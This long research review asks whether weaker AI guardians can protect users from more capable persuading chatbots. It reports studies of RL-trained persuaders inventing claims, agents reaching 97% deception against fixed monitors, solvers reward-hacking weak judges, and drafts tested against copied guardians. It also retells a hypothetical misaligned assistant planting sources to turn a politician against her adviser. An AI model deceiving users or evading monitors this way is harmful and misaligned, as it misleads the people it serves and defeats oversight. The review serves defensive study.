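As the persuader improves, the user and the guardian at first get worse at spotting manipulation by about the same amount, so the guardian remains just as useful. After that, it becomes less and less useful. If the guardian were no better than the user at spotting manipulation, the last column would be zero however weak the persuader was. This simple model leaves out the possibility that the user and the guardian notice different things.

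Even a gradual decline in protection can reach a point where the guardian does more harm than good, because false alarms continue as real detections fall. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the guardian's benefits and harms in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment with people balance when about 20% of conversations are manipulative. If a stronger persuader halved the guardian's protection and the harm to honest conversations stayed the same, that share would rise to 33%. If the guardian lowered the persuader's success by only 6 points, the share would be 59%, and a guardian that was always on would do most users more harm than good.

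A real collapse in protection is also possible if much stronger persuaders do something that no current model does. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an experiment in which a weaker model judged a stronger one, warns that a much wider gap might produce qualitatively different failures. Its two models had similar designs and training data. Most pairings in this area are similarly close, so a smooth trend among them can't rule out a sudden drop at wider gaps.

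Protection probably won't decline in the same way for every kind of manipulation. Checking a fee against a published schedule is like the counting game. Once the guardian can do it reliably, a more capable persuader gains nothing by lying about the number. Working out which of a hundred true facts a pension adviser has left out is more like Mafia, where extra ability keeps helping both sides. Against a persuader that slowly changes what someone values, today's guardians may still be on the lower plateau, where a somewhat better model would protect users no better than a weak one.

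## What happens when the persuader adapts to the guardian?

In almost all the experiments so far, the persuader behaved the same way whether or not a guardian was catching it. But a real persuader can adapt. For example, the company behind a broker's chatbot sees which conversations end in a sale and can retrain the chatbot to have more conversations like those.

Suppose a chatbot has two sales pitches. The guardian stops 90% of attempts with the first and 10% with the second, and every attempt it misses makes a sale. The chatbot starts by using the first pitch nine times out of ten, so a test at this point would show the guardian stopping 82% of attempts. The company then sets each pitch's share of attempts to match its share of sales. After one adjustment, the chatbot uses the two pitches equally often and the guardian stops 50% of attempts. After two more, it stops about 11%. The guardian's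 stop rate for each pitch hasn't changed, but the chatbot now mostly uses the one the guardian usually misses.

Nobody at the company has to intend this, or even know that guardians exist. The pressure depends on how many customers have one. If only one customer in twenty had a guardian, the first pitch would succeed 95.5% of the time and the second 99.5%, so the sales figures would barely favour the second. Guardians may stay effective longest while they are rare, unless the chatbot can tell who has one.

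### Persuaders trained on results

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small models to persuade. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score. The models played prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and another model played a juror who began 10% convinced of the defendant's guilt. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easy to count.

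The score depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved. Training increased that movement from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger one. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, although nobody had told the models to lie. Invention and misrepresentation were among the strategies most closely associated with a persuaded juror, but logical argument was too.

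The persuader's invented claims were easier to recognise as false late in training than at the start. If nobody checks a persuader's claims during training, it isn't rewarded for making them hard to check, so a guardian might do fairly well against it.

Wei and colleagues then had an auditing model read each transcript, and they deducted points from the prosecutor for every manipulative strategy the auditor found. The number of these strategies fell by more than half, and the prosecutors' persuasiveness improved by only about 27%, much less than without the penalties. Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, while distortion of the facts was harder to remove. This suggests that a persuader under scrutiny would first give up the open pressure that guardians catch most easily.

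The real improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because the same auditor imposed the penalties and counted the results. A prosecutor that had learned to hide manipulation from this auditor would score as well as one that had stopped manipulating.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also made small models significantly more persuasive with reinforcement learning. The persuader in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) was trained on simulated listeners and was also effective on listener models that were not used in its training. A company could therefore train its chatbot on simulated customers before it spoke to real ones.

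### Fixed monitors and monitors that keep learning

A guardian can adapt too. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents on tasks that offered a way to cheat, such as taking answers from a forbidden source. A monitor read a record of the agent's actions and could flag them as deceptive. If a third model, the verifier, confirmed the deception, the agent lost reward.

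With a fixed monitor, deception fell at first and then rose sharply. Once a deceptive answer got past the monitor, training reinforced it. In role-plays where the agent had to decide whether to admit a mistake or a hidden motive, an agent with 8 billion parameters eventually deceived the user 97% of the time under one fixed monitor. The rate was 7% when the monitor also kept training, and effectively the same, 6%, when that monitor was a weaker one with 3 billion parameters. The weaker monitor caught less deception early on and usually needed more updates.

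This is the most encouraging result for weak overseers facing an opponent that adapts, but the monitor had advantages that a guardian lacks. The monitor could see the agent's actions as well as its messages to the user, and the verifier was as large as the agent. Confirmed accusations also changed the agent itself, whereas a guardian can only make the broker lose a sale. Losing a sale gives the broker as much reason to hide its manipulation as to stop it.

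The monitor also had to quote the behaviour it objected to and its evidence, and a simple text search rejected any quotation that wasn't in the record. Without that search, the verifier approved about half of the false accusations, and the agent used the forbidden source almost every time. One likely reason is that an agent gains little by behaving well if it gets accused anyway.

Li, Liu and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised version of this game, every stable outcome has an honest agent and an accurate monitor if two conditions hold. The first is that the error in the verifier's average score is always less than half the monitor's reward for a correct accusation. The second is that the penalties outweigh what the agent gains by deceiving. The verifier can therefore be imperfect, but it still has to rank true accusations above false ones.

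The predictability of a monitor's mistakes may matter more than their number. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that training worked better with less accurate simulated monitors whose errors followed no pattern than with more accurate monitors whose errors the model could learn.

### A judge alone, a critic and a rebuttal

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, tests how much a critic helps when a model trains against a weaker judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward, and reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash worked on competition mathematics problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself.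 Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

When the judge worked alone, its approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to sway the judge by adding material unrelated to the mathematics. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned points when the judge rejected a solution. The researchers tracked the judge's accuracy using the correlation between its verdicts and the correct answers, where 1 means they always match and 0 means the judge does no better than chance.

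| What supplied the reward | Solver's peak accuracy | Judge's agreement with the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell steadily |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stayed stable for much longer |
| The correct answers | 77.3% | No judge |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. Peak accuracy rose by only two points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling. This stability matters more in practice, because developers without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

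Letting the solver rebut the critic made no difference with this judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Now the critic helped, and adding the rebuttal helped further. With both, the solver trained with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and a critic. The rebuttal therefore made up for part of the judge's weakness, even though both sides often bluffed or relied on emphasis.

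The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote at length and won almost every debate, so the researchers capped its criticisms at between 50 and 150 words. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but they earned reward only when the judge rejected one, and late in training they rarely conceded. A guardian rewarded whenever its user turned down an offer could similarly learn to raise constant false alarms.

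In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to train critics. The critics learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved slowly at convincing the judge of the truth. A guardian may similarly be better at detecting a problem than at convincing others that it exists.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less encouraging result. Their solver became more accurate, but their critic learned to win with baseless criticism, and exploitation of the judge got worse during training. The DeepMind team points out that it used more capable models and harder problems, whereas Wells and colleagues' starting model had already mastered most of their problems. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains the worse result.

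Neither experiment involved a critic weaker than the solver. In mathematics, a solver can also win honestly, by giving the right answer. When the DeepMind researchers told their solver to give wrong answers, training led it back to right ones, probably because right answers made it easier to win. But a chatbot deployed to sell one particular fund can't switch to recommending a better one.

### Choosing the draft that gets through

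A company can exploit a fixed guardian without training anything if it has a copy to test against. If the guardian has a 90% chance of catching each manipulative draft, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 drafts gets through is 88%. Some guardians are easy to copy because anyone can download a small model such as Gemma 3 4B.

The research group Arcadia Alignment tried this kind of selection in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers picked the ones a weaker judge rated highest. On a set of programming problems, picking from more solutions made the judge approve more often but made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. On a set of visual puzzles, selection improved accuracy even without a critic, so selecting for a weak judge's approval doesn't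 always do harm.

Selecting the critic's most effective criticisms as well made no measurable difference. A fixed critic was enough here, whereas a fixed monitor failed in the experiments by Li, Liu and colleagues. Picking the best of at most 20 drafts puts much less pressure on a judge than a long training run does, and Arcadia Alignment suggests that improving the critic might matter under stronger pressure. A fixed guardian could therefore protect users from a company that occasionally rewrites its pitch, but fail against one that retrains its chatbot every week.

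A more intelligent guardian may not solve this permanently. In a post about the debate experiment, the DeepMind team suggests that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something else in the process prevents this.

### Can the persuader talk the guardian round?

The guardian reads everything the persuader writes, so the persuader can try to influence it as well as the user. Being an observer gives the guardian some protection. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), every model became harder to persuade when it took a third person's perspective, although the effect varied with the persuasive strategy. The models also relied more than people do on signs of credibility and less on emotional engagement. A guardian might therefore be swayed too easily by a pitch full of credentials, and underestimate how well an emotional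 pitch is working on the user.

Weaker models seem much easier to persuade. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* gave models correct arguments after wrong answers to exam questions and misleading arguments after right ones. After three rounds, GPT-4o had corrected 85% of its wrong answers and abandoned 51% of its right ones. (The 27% given earlier is GPT-4o's final accuracy across all the questions, including those it first got wrong.) Llama 3.1 8B corrected 99% of its wrong answers but abandoned 97% of its right ones, so it hardly distinguished good arguments from bad.

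*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found a similar difference on moral questions. The more capable models kept their position when two others opposed it and one supported it, and gave way only when all three opposed it. The two less capable models gave way roughly in proportion to the opposition. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), newer models resisted social pressure better than older ones but still yielded to arguments about their own reliability.

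*SPINE* (2026), a test of how models respond to many rounds of pressure, offers one explanation. Safety training penalises models for endorsing stereotypes, so they learn to keep rejecting stereotypes under pressure, but no equivalent training teaches them to defend a correct factual claim against someone who keeps arguing.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* extends a 2024 method that trains a model both to resist misleading arguments and to accept valid corrections. On safety questions, this training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy under misleading persuasion from 4% to 77%.

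Training a guardian only to resist pressure can also make it reject valid corrections. In *Resist and Update* (2026), a model trained this way withstood every newly worded pressure attempt, but changed its answer only 1% of the time when it should have. Such a guardian would keep warning about a hidden fee after the chatbot had disclosed it. An alternative that required no training resisted 92% of pressure attempts and still updated in essentially every case where it should have. But both studies used prepared arguments, and a persuader that learns from its failures could look for new ones.

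### When a false claim looks like ordinary help

An AI system that people trust enough might not have to get past a guardian. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* considers systems that outperform people at all remote work and pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It argues that such a system would be most dangerous because it is nearly always right and people do better by trusting it, and that people are wrong to imagine AI persuasion as a salesman pushing a product.

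In the essay's example, an AI assistant wants a politician to distrust a longtime adviser. It mentions its concern in its usual helpful tone. Over the next month, the politician also sees a think-tank report criticising the adviser's record and a flood of messages from constituents demanding what the adviser opposed. The assistant wrote or amplified much of this. When the politician asks for counterarguments to the claim, the assistant supplies the weakest it can find.

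The politician might mistakenly count these as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose she starts out 50% sure, and each source is right 80% of the time. Six independent sources that agree should make her 99.98% sure. If all six are repeating one AI system's claim, she should be only 80% sure, and less if she suspects the system has a motive to mislead her.

A guardian reading the conversation would see a polite, well-supported warning. If, like the guardian Wachowiak and colleagues tested, it had instructions to ignore routine requests, it would probably stay silent. Looking up the claim might make matters worse, because the guardian could find the same six sources and treat them as confirmation.

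A commenter on the essay replies that politicians already depend on technical advisers with their own biases, and that these advisers' influence has not been disastrous. He expects AI advisers to be similar as long as decision-makers can still understand the issues. The essay's author answers that a human adviser could rarely influence many other decision-makers at once, and that politicians used to do most of the important thinking themselves. The two largely agree that people would be tempted to defer to the more capable systems on every strategic question, but the commenter objects to calling this persuasion.

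### How many checks does the persuader have to fool?

To keep such a deception going, the persuader has to fool everyone who might expose it, for as long as it matters. Suppose one independent check each month has a 5% chance of exposing the lie. The chance of exposure over two years is then 71%, or 99.8% with five such checks a month. Copies of an AI system also need a way to coordinate their stories, such as a shared memory, and that could leave evidence. People also learn from exposure whom to distrust, though only imperfectly, as Jones and colleagues found.

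The essay's author doubts that the truth will prevail so reliably. Tobacco executives maintained for years that smoking was safe, despite others' attempts to correct them. An assistant that summarises someone's reading can also leave out the correction or present it unfairly. A competing AI system could expose a lie, but only if it was trying to and was able to find it. The DeepMind team similarly warns that debate works only if both sides are trying to win. Two already misaligned systems could cooperate to fool the judge.

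The figures of 71% and 99.8% therefore depend on the checks being independent. Independent checks are realistic for the broker, whose customers can consult a regulator, a newspaper or a rival firm, but much less so for a government where one AI system drafts the reports, sorts the messages and briefs the staff. Time also helps only with decisions people can reverse. If the politician dismisses her adviser in the first month and discovers the lie two years later, it may be too late to undo the decisions she made without him.

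## What can make up for lower capability?

In most of the experiments so far, the guardian read the persuader's messages and sent notes to the user. A guardian could also do things that take less skill than spotting a trick or winning an argument, such as rewriting the messages before the user sees them or delaying a payment until the next day.

### Changing what reaches the user

Suppose the broker's chatbot writes, "Smart savers like you are already in this award-winning fund, and I'd hate for you to miss another year of 9% growth." A small guardian model could pass this on to the user as "The fund has won an award and grew by 9% last year." This removes the flattery and the appeal to regret, and the guardian doesn't have to recognise either as manipulation.

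But the chatbot still chose both facts, and the fee is still missing. If the 9% were false, the plain version would repeat it, because rewriting is meant to preserve a message's meaning, even when that meaning is false or one-sided. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which considers AI systems that manipulate a company's own employees, predicts that rephrasing will work best against influence that comes from presentation and will have very little effect on deception, reasoned argument or inducements such as bribes. If that is right, a rewriter might remove part of the nine-point effect that rhetorical techniques had in Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates.

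Rewriting can also lose useful content. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) measured this in a model trained on another model's answers. The trained model got better at mathematics but also picked up a hidden preference for an animal. Rewriting each answer in one pass cut the preference from 34% to 5%, but it also cut accuracy in mathematics from 77% to 53%. Rewriting in smaller chunks kept accuracy at 73% but left the preference at 11%.

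People reading advice aren't models in training, so these figures don't apply to them. Still, a rewriter that shortens a message from a broker's chatbot could leave out an exit charge that the chatbot had disclosed. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a less powerful rewriter may miss details, although rewriting did not lower average text quality in its test. A guardian could reduce this risk by letting the user see the original message.

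The guardian could also rewrite the user's messages so that the persuader learns less about their age, mood or background. The benefit is unclear. Wachowiak and colleagues found no significant benefit from giving their persuader a personality profile, and they describe earlier research as mixed. Two studies found that GPT-3 or GPT-4 persuaded people better with personal information, while another found that GPT-4 did not. Hiding too much would also make honest advice worse. For example, a broker needs to know when the customer will want the money back.

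The evidence for limiting message length is better. When Hackenburg and colleagues had AI systems write no more and no faster than humans do, the systems lost their lead over specially coached debaters. But a persuader can still manipulate people with short messages, as one did in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment using at most four sentences at a time.

Developers can also limit the form and duration of contact. A developer testing a new model might allow text before voice or video, and require an hour's break after each hour of conversation. These rules rely on manipulation building up gradually, but a sales chat about a fund can be over in ten minutes. Limiting the model to code or mathematical proofs would leave much less room for persuasion, but would also rule out most of the advice people want from a chatbot.

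### Finding the tricks in advance

A guardian has less to work out during a conversation if it already has a list of manipulation techniques. In *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022), Davidson proposes using powerful AI systems to compile one. A persuader AI trains in a secure environment to convince people of statements the researchers know to be true or false, and it may use manipulation if that works. An analyser AI studies the conversations and describes the techniques in terms people can understand. Simpler detector AIs learn to recognise those techniques, and people check random samples of the results.

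The persuader then tries again with people who have a detector's help, so it has to look for new techniques. Researchers repeat the cycle until the persuader stops finding any, and start again with each new generation of models. They never release the version they trained to manipulate. A released model may be more capable than the detector, but it hasn't had the same practice at manipulation, and the detector has already learned from a version that has.

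That advantage depends on who trains the persuader. A developer can decide not to release its manipulative version, but a broker can train its own chatbot to make sales. The detector would then face a chatbot that is practised at persuasion and might have learned techniques the researchers hadn't found.

Recognising a technique doesn't show whether the speaker is honest. Davidson distinguishes techniques that work almost as well for falsehoods as for truths from those that work much better for truths. If 5% of advisers are dishonest, and they use a certain technique three times as often as honest ones, an adviser who uses it has about a 14% chance of being dishonest. The guardian might then reasonably ask a question, but it would have little basis for an accusation.

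*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* comes close to testing the detection stage. With help from outside experts, the researchers defined eight manipulative cues and used a language model to detect them in chatbot replies. Its results matched the labels 94.8% of the time on the main validation set, but only 57.3% of the time on a set chosen to include difficult cases. Two people labelled the difficult set from written definitions, and some of the mismatches may have been due to their mistakes. Even so, people who checked only a random sample of a detector's work would mostly see ordinary cases and could overestimate its accuracy, so they would also need to check a separate sample of borderline cases.

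Davidson guesses that the method might let people supervise systems trained with 100 times more effective computing power than they otherwise could, but doubts that it would work for superintelligent ones. Some techniques may be beyond human understanding, and others may appear only in situations that the researchers didn't test. The method also misses some omissions, such as a chatbot never mentioning anything good about a group, because no single conversation contains a recognisable technique. Researchers could detect this by measuring the chatbot's average tone towards different groups, but a guardian that sees only one user's chats couldn't.

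A reader of the proposal objected that learning to resist a technique may be no easier than learning to use it. If so, a leaked list would help manipulators before most people had any defence. The evidence on resistance is mixed. Orchinik and Rand's short warning helped, but in Liu and colleagues' study, people who said they knew a rhetorical technique fared no better. Detectors avoid part of the problem because users don't have to learn anything, but a company could still test its drafts on any detector it can download.

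### Supplying the missing facts

The user doesn't learn about the fund's fee from either rewriting or detection. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) proposes "defensive systems" that add useful context to what other AI systems write, which they can do without working out what the other system intended.

In his proposal, a person is in semi-ideal conditions for a choice if they have seen all the publicly available information that bears on it and have had enough time to think it over. A statement is manipulative if it tends to lead them to an option that, under those conditions, they would consider worse than the one they would have chosen without the statement. It is deceptive if it tends to move their beliefs further from what they would believe under those conditions. Suppose a saver thinks there is a 30% chance that a fund suits them, but would say 60% under semi-ideal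 conditions. A message that raises their estimate to 80% isn't deceptive, because 80 is closer to 60 than 30 is, but one that raises it to 95% is deceptive, because 95 is further away.

The definition doesn't require anyone to decide what the user ought to value, or even to assume that the user reasons well. Researchers could in principle measure how far a statement misleads people by giving some of them the relevant information and time to investigate. Doing this for every model would be impractical, so Tarsney suggests training a defensive system on a limited number of these investigations, rewarding it for notes that move people towards the views they reach after investigating at length.

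Such a note might be "This fund charges 2% a year, and similar index funds charge about 0.2%." It is useful whether the chatbot left out the fee deliberately or by mistake, and it contains no accusation, so it should do less harm to honest conversations than a false alarm. The note does have to be true, and Tarsney acknowledges that the approach depends on stopping models from inventing facts, which he expects to become easier as they improve.

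He also argues that a defensive system could help against more capable agents, meaning systems that pursue goals over time, without being an agent itself. One reason is that giving someone full information may be enough to lead them towards the view they would reach with it, while leading them away takes planning and may depend on their never seeing certain facts. The other reason is that a liar has to work to keep each new statement consistent with the earlier ones, while a truthful system doesn't.

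In support, Tarsney points out that most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets, and that Einstein couldn't persuade the world to give up nuclear weapons. These examples show that intelligence doesn't automatically make humans persuasive. They are weaker evidence about persuaders far beyond the human range, and laws and damaged reputations also hold scams back. Tarsney himself describes a carmaker that advertises a safety award and leaves out a rival's award from a more credible organisation, which misleads buyers without any lies that have to be kept consistent. A false story can also be perfectly coherent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes the same limit in models that share a consistent mistake, which leaves no contradiction for a checker to find.

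Some of the guardian's advantages would have to come from outside the guardian itself. Tarsney suggests giving it full information about the system it watches while telling that system as little as possible about the guardian. He also considers laws requiring AI-generated content to carry a record of the prompt behind it. The user's guardian could then see that the broker had told its AI to sell the high-fee fund. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a notice quoting a chatbot's instructions roughly halved the chatbot's influence.

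Supplying context is much harder when the persuader controls the sources. The politician's AI assistant, for example, wants her to distrust an adviser and has written or amplified much of what she reads about him. Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions include all publicly available information, and much of the information about the adviser now comes from the assistant. If reading all of it would leave her 80% sure that he was unreliable, a false accusation that raised her estimate from 20% to 80% would count as helpful under Tarsney's definition. A defensive system that looked for context would find the assistant's planted material and add it. The broker's case is easier because the chatbot can't alter the documents the fund has filed with a regulator.

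The guardian could do better by tracing where each source came from. It could treat six versions of one claim as a single source, and give more weight to records that existed before the assistant did. Tarsney also wants to stop AI agents from impersonating people, for example by sending all their communications through a system that adds a digital signature. A letter the assistant wrote in a voter's name would then carry the assistant's signature, unless a human accomplice passed it on. None of this requires a very capable guardian, but someone has to keep the records and enforce the rules before the persuader can interfere with them.

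### Several guardians at once

A user who doesn't trust one small guardian could run three and follow the majority. By Condorcet's jury theorem, this helps when each guardian is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent. If each is right 80% of the time, the majority vote is right about 90% of the time with three guardians and 94% with five. If each is right less than half the time, voting makes things worse. In *STRIVE* (2026), a jury of five models that judged poorly on their own was right 33% of the time, while its best member was right 47% of the time.

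Independence is the harder condition to meet. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges of whether answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct. The best judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best jury of three 89.61%. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, a jury of three judges that accurate would have been right about 97% of the time. The judges were also given the correct answers, which a guardian usually lacks. Letting small juries debate their verdicts made them less accurate than their strongest member alone, perhaps because a confidently wrong judge could persuade one that had been right.

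In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote can't select a right answer that only a few models give.

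If *N* judges make mistakes with an average correlation of *r*, their votes are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*)

Six judges with a correlation of 0.4 are worth two independent judges, and adding more could not raise this above 2.5 unless the correlation fell. These figures are realistic. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies on one set of comparisons, so buying guardians from several companies may achieve little. Six leading models were worth 1.88 independent votes. Adding five open-weight models, which anyone can download, raised this to 3.83, even though they were less accurate on that test.

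A weaker guardian can therefore help a panel of stronger ones, because it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. In Carro and colleagues' debate experiments, panels of three different models were right 59.9% of the time before they read the debate, compared with 51.1% for panels of three copies of one model.

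Variety isn't always necessary, though. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), three copies of one model discussed whether pieces of reasoning were sound and scored 72.5, compared with 60.7 for a single copy. Copies of a stronger model scored 82.3, about as high as mixed juries, so capability seemed to matter more than variety. The judges in *SLMJURY* may have gained less because they already had the answers and made fewer random mistakes that a second opinion could correct.

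A persuader could also try to corrupt part of the panel. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky show that one corrupted judge can shift an ordinary average by any amount, and they propose a more robust way to combine scores. But *RoPoLL* also explains that no rule is reliable once most of the judges are corrupted, because together they can imitate any verdict. If the panel is three copies of the same guardian, a single trick may corrupt all of them.

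Guardians could instead specialise, with one checking fees and another looking for pressure. The five small models in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) detected different harms in medical answers. One was especially sensitive to privacy breaches and another to psychological and economic harm. But the jury used the median of the five scores, so the model most sensitive to privacy breaches rarely affected the result.

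A team of guardians would benefit from specialists only if it warned the user whenever any one of them objected. Suppose three independent guardians each catch half of all manipulation and raise a false alarm in 5% of honest conversations. If the team warns the user only when a majority objects, it catches 50% of manipulation and raises a false alarm in under 1% of honest conversations. If it warns the user when any guardian objects, it catches 88% but raises a false alarm in 14%.

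### Postponing the decision

The guardians in the trials could only advise. If the user agreed in advance, a guardian could also hold a payment for a day or end a conversation. It would then have less need to prove the persuader wrong, because it could act even when it couldn't tell whether the persuader was wrong.

Disagreement among models could help it decide when to do this. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested which signs predicted when a model's verdict would be unstable. The best predictor was the size of the majority among nine models, with an average correlation of 0.59 in magnitude, compared with 0.42 for how often a model repeated its verdict when asked again. So a jury that is poor at correcting mistakes may still be good at showing that a question is hard, though it gives no warning when all its members make the same mistake.

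Delay also gives the user the time that Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions require. A false deadline puts much less pressure on a user who can't pay until tomorrow, and they can look up the fee or ask a friend in the meantime.

More time doesn't necessarily lead people to the truth. *Confirmation bias* (2026), a study of how people check AI answers, found that participants became more confident in wrong answers after doing their own research online. A user told to "do some research" might search for reasons to buy the fund they already like. The guardian would do better to give them a specific question to research, such as what it would cost to leave the fund after a year.

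Refusing outright is safer than delaying, but it loses more good advice. *Theoria* (2026) gives an idea of how much. Three automated checkers reviewed answers to very difficult exam questions, and the paper compared rules for how many checkers had to approve an answer.

| Approval needed from | Answers accepted | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one checker | 140 | 125 | 15 |
| At least two | 109 | 102 | 7 |
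| All three | 67 | 65 | 2 |

Requiring all three checkers to agree, instead of any one, kept out 13 wrong answers but also lost 60 right ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 4.6 times as bad as losing a right one, which might be true for a transfer of someone's life savings but not for a choice of hotel. Persuaders would also choose claims that get past the checkers, so the tradeoff could be worse in practice.

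Taking a smaller step can avoid much of this downside, as when guarded users offered the honest coding agent individual files instead of a whole folder. Someone unsure about a fund could invest a small amount first, as long as there was no large exit charge. A small investment wouldn't show that the fund was a poor choice over 20 years, but it would limit the loss while they found out more.

Delay can also help the persuader. If the broker's chatbot is used to keep a customer in an expensive fund, a guardian that delays the switch out of it earns the broker another day's fees. Waiting can do serious harm when the advice concerns urgent medical treatment. A guardian that can delay decisions therefore has to account for what happens if the user does nothing.

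The persuader could also talk the user into switching the guardian off. A hold offers little protection if the user can cancel it instantly, but if they can't cancel it at all, whoever controls the guardian has power over the user's money. One compromise is to let the user remove the guardian's power to delay payments, but only after a waiting period as long as the hold itself.

Organisations can go further by separating the people who talk to a persuader from those who can act on its advice. For example, an AI developer could let only a few employees talk to a newly trained model, and give them no access to its code or security settings. Even if the model won over one of them, that employee could do little for it directly. The arrangement fails if that employee can persuade a colleague who has access.
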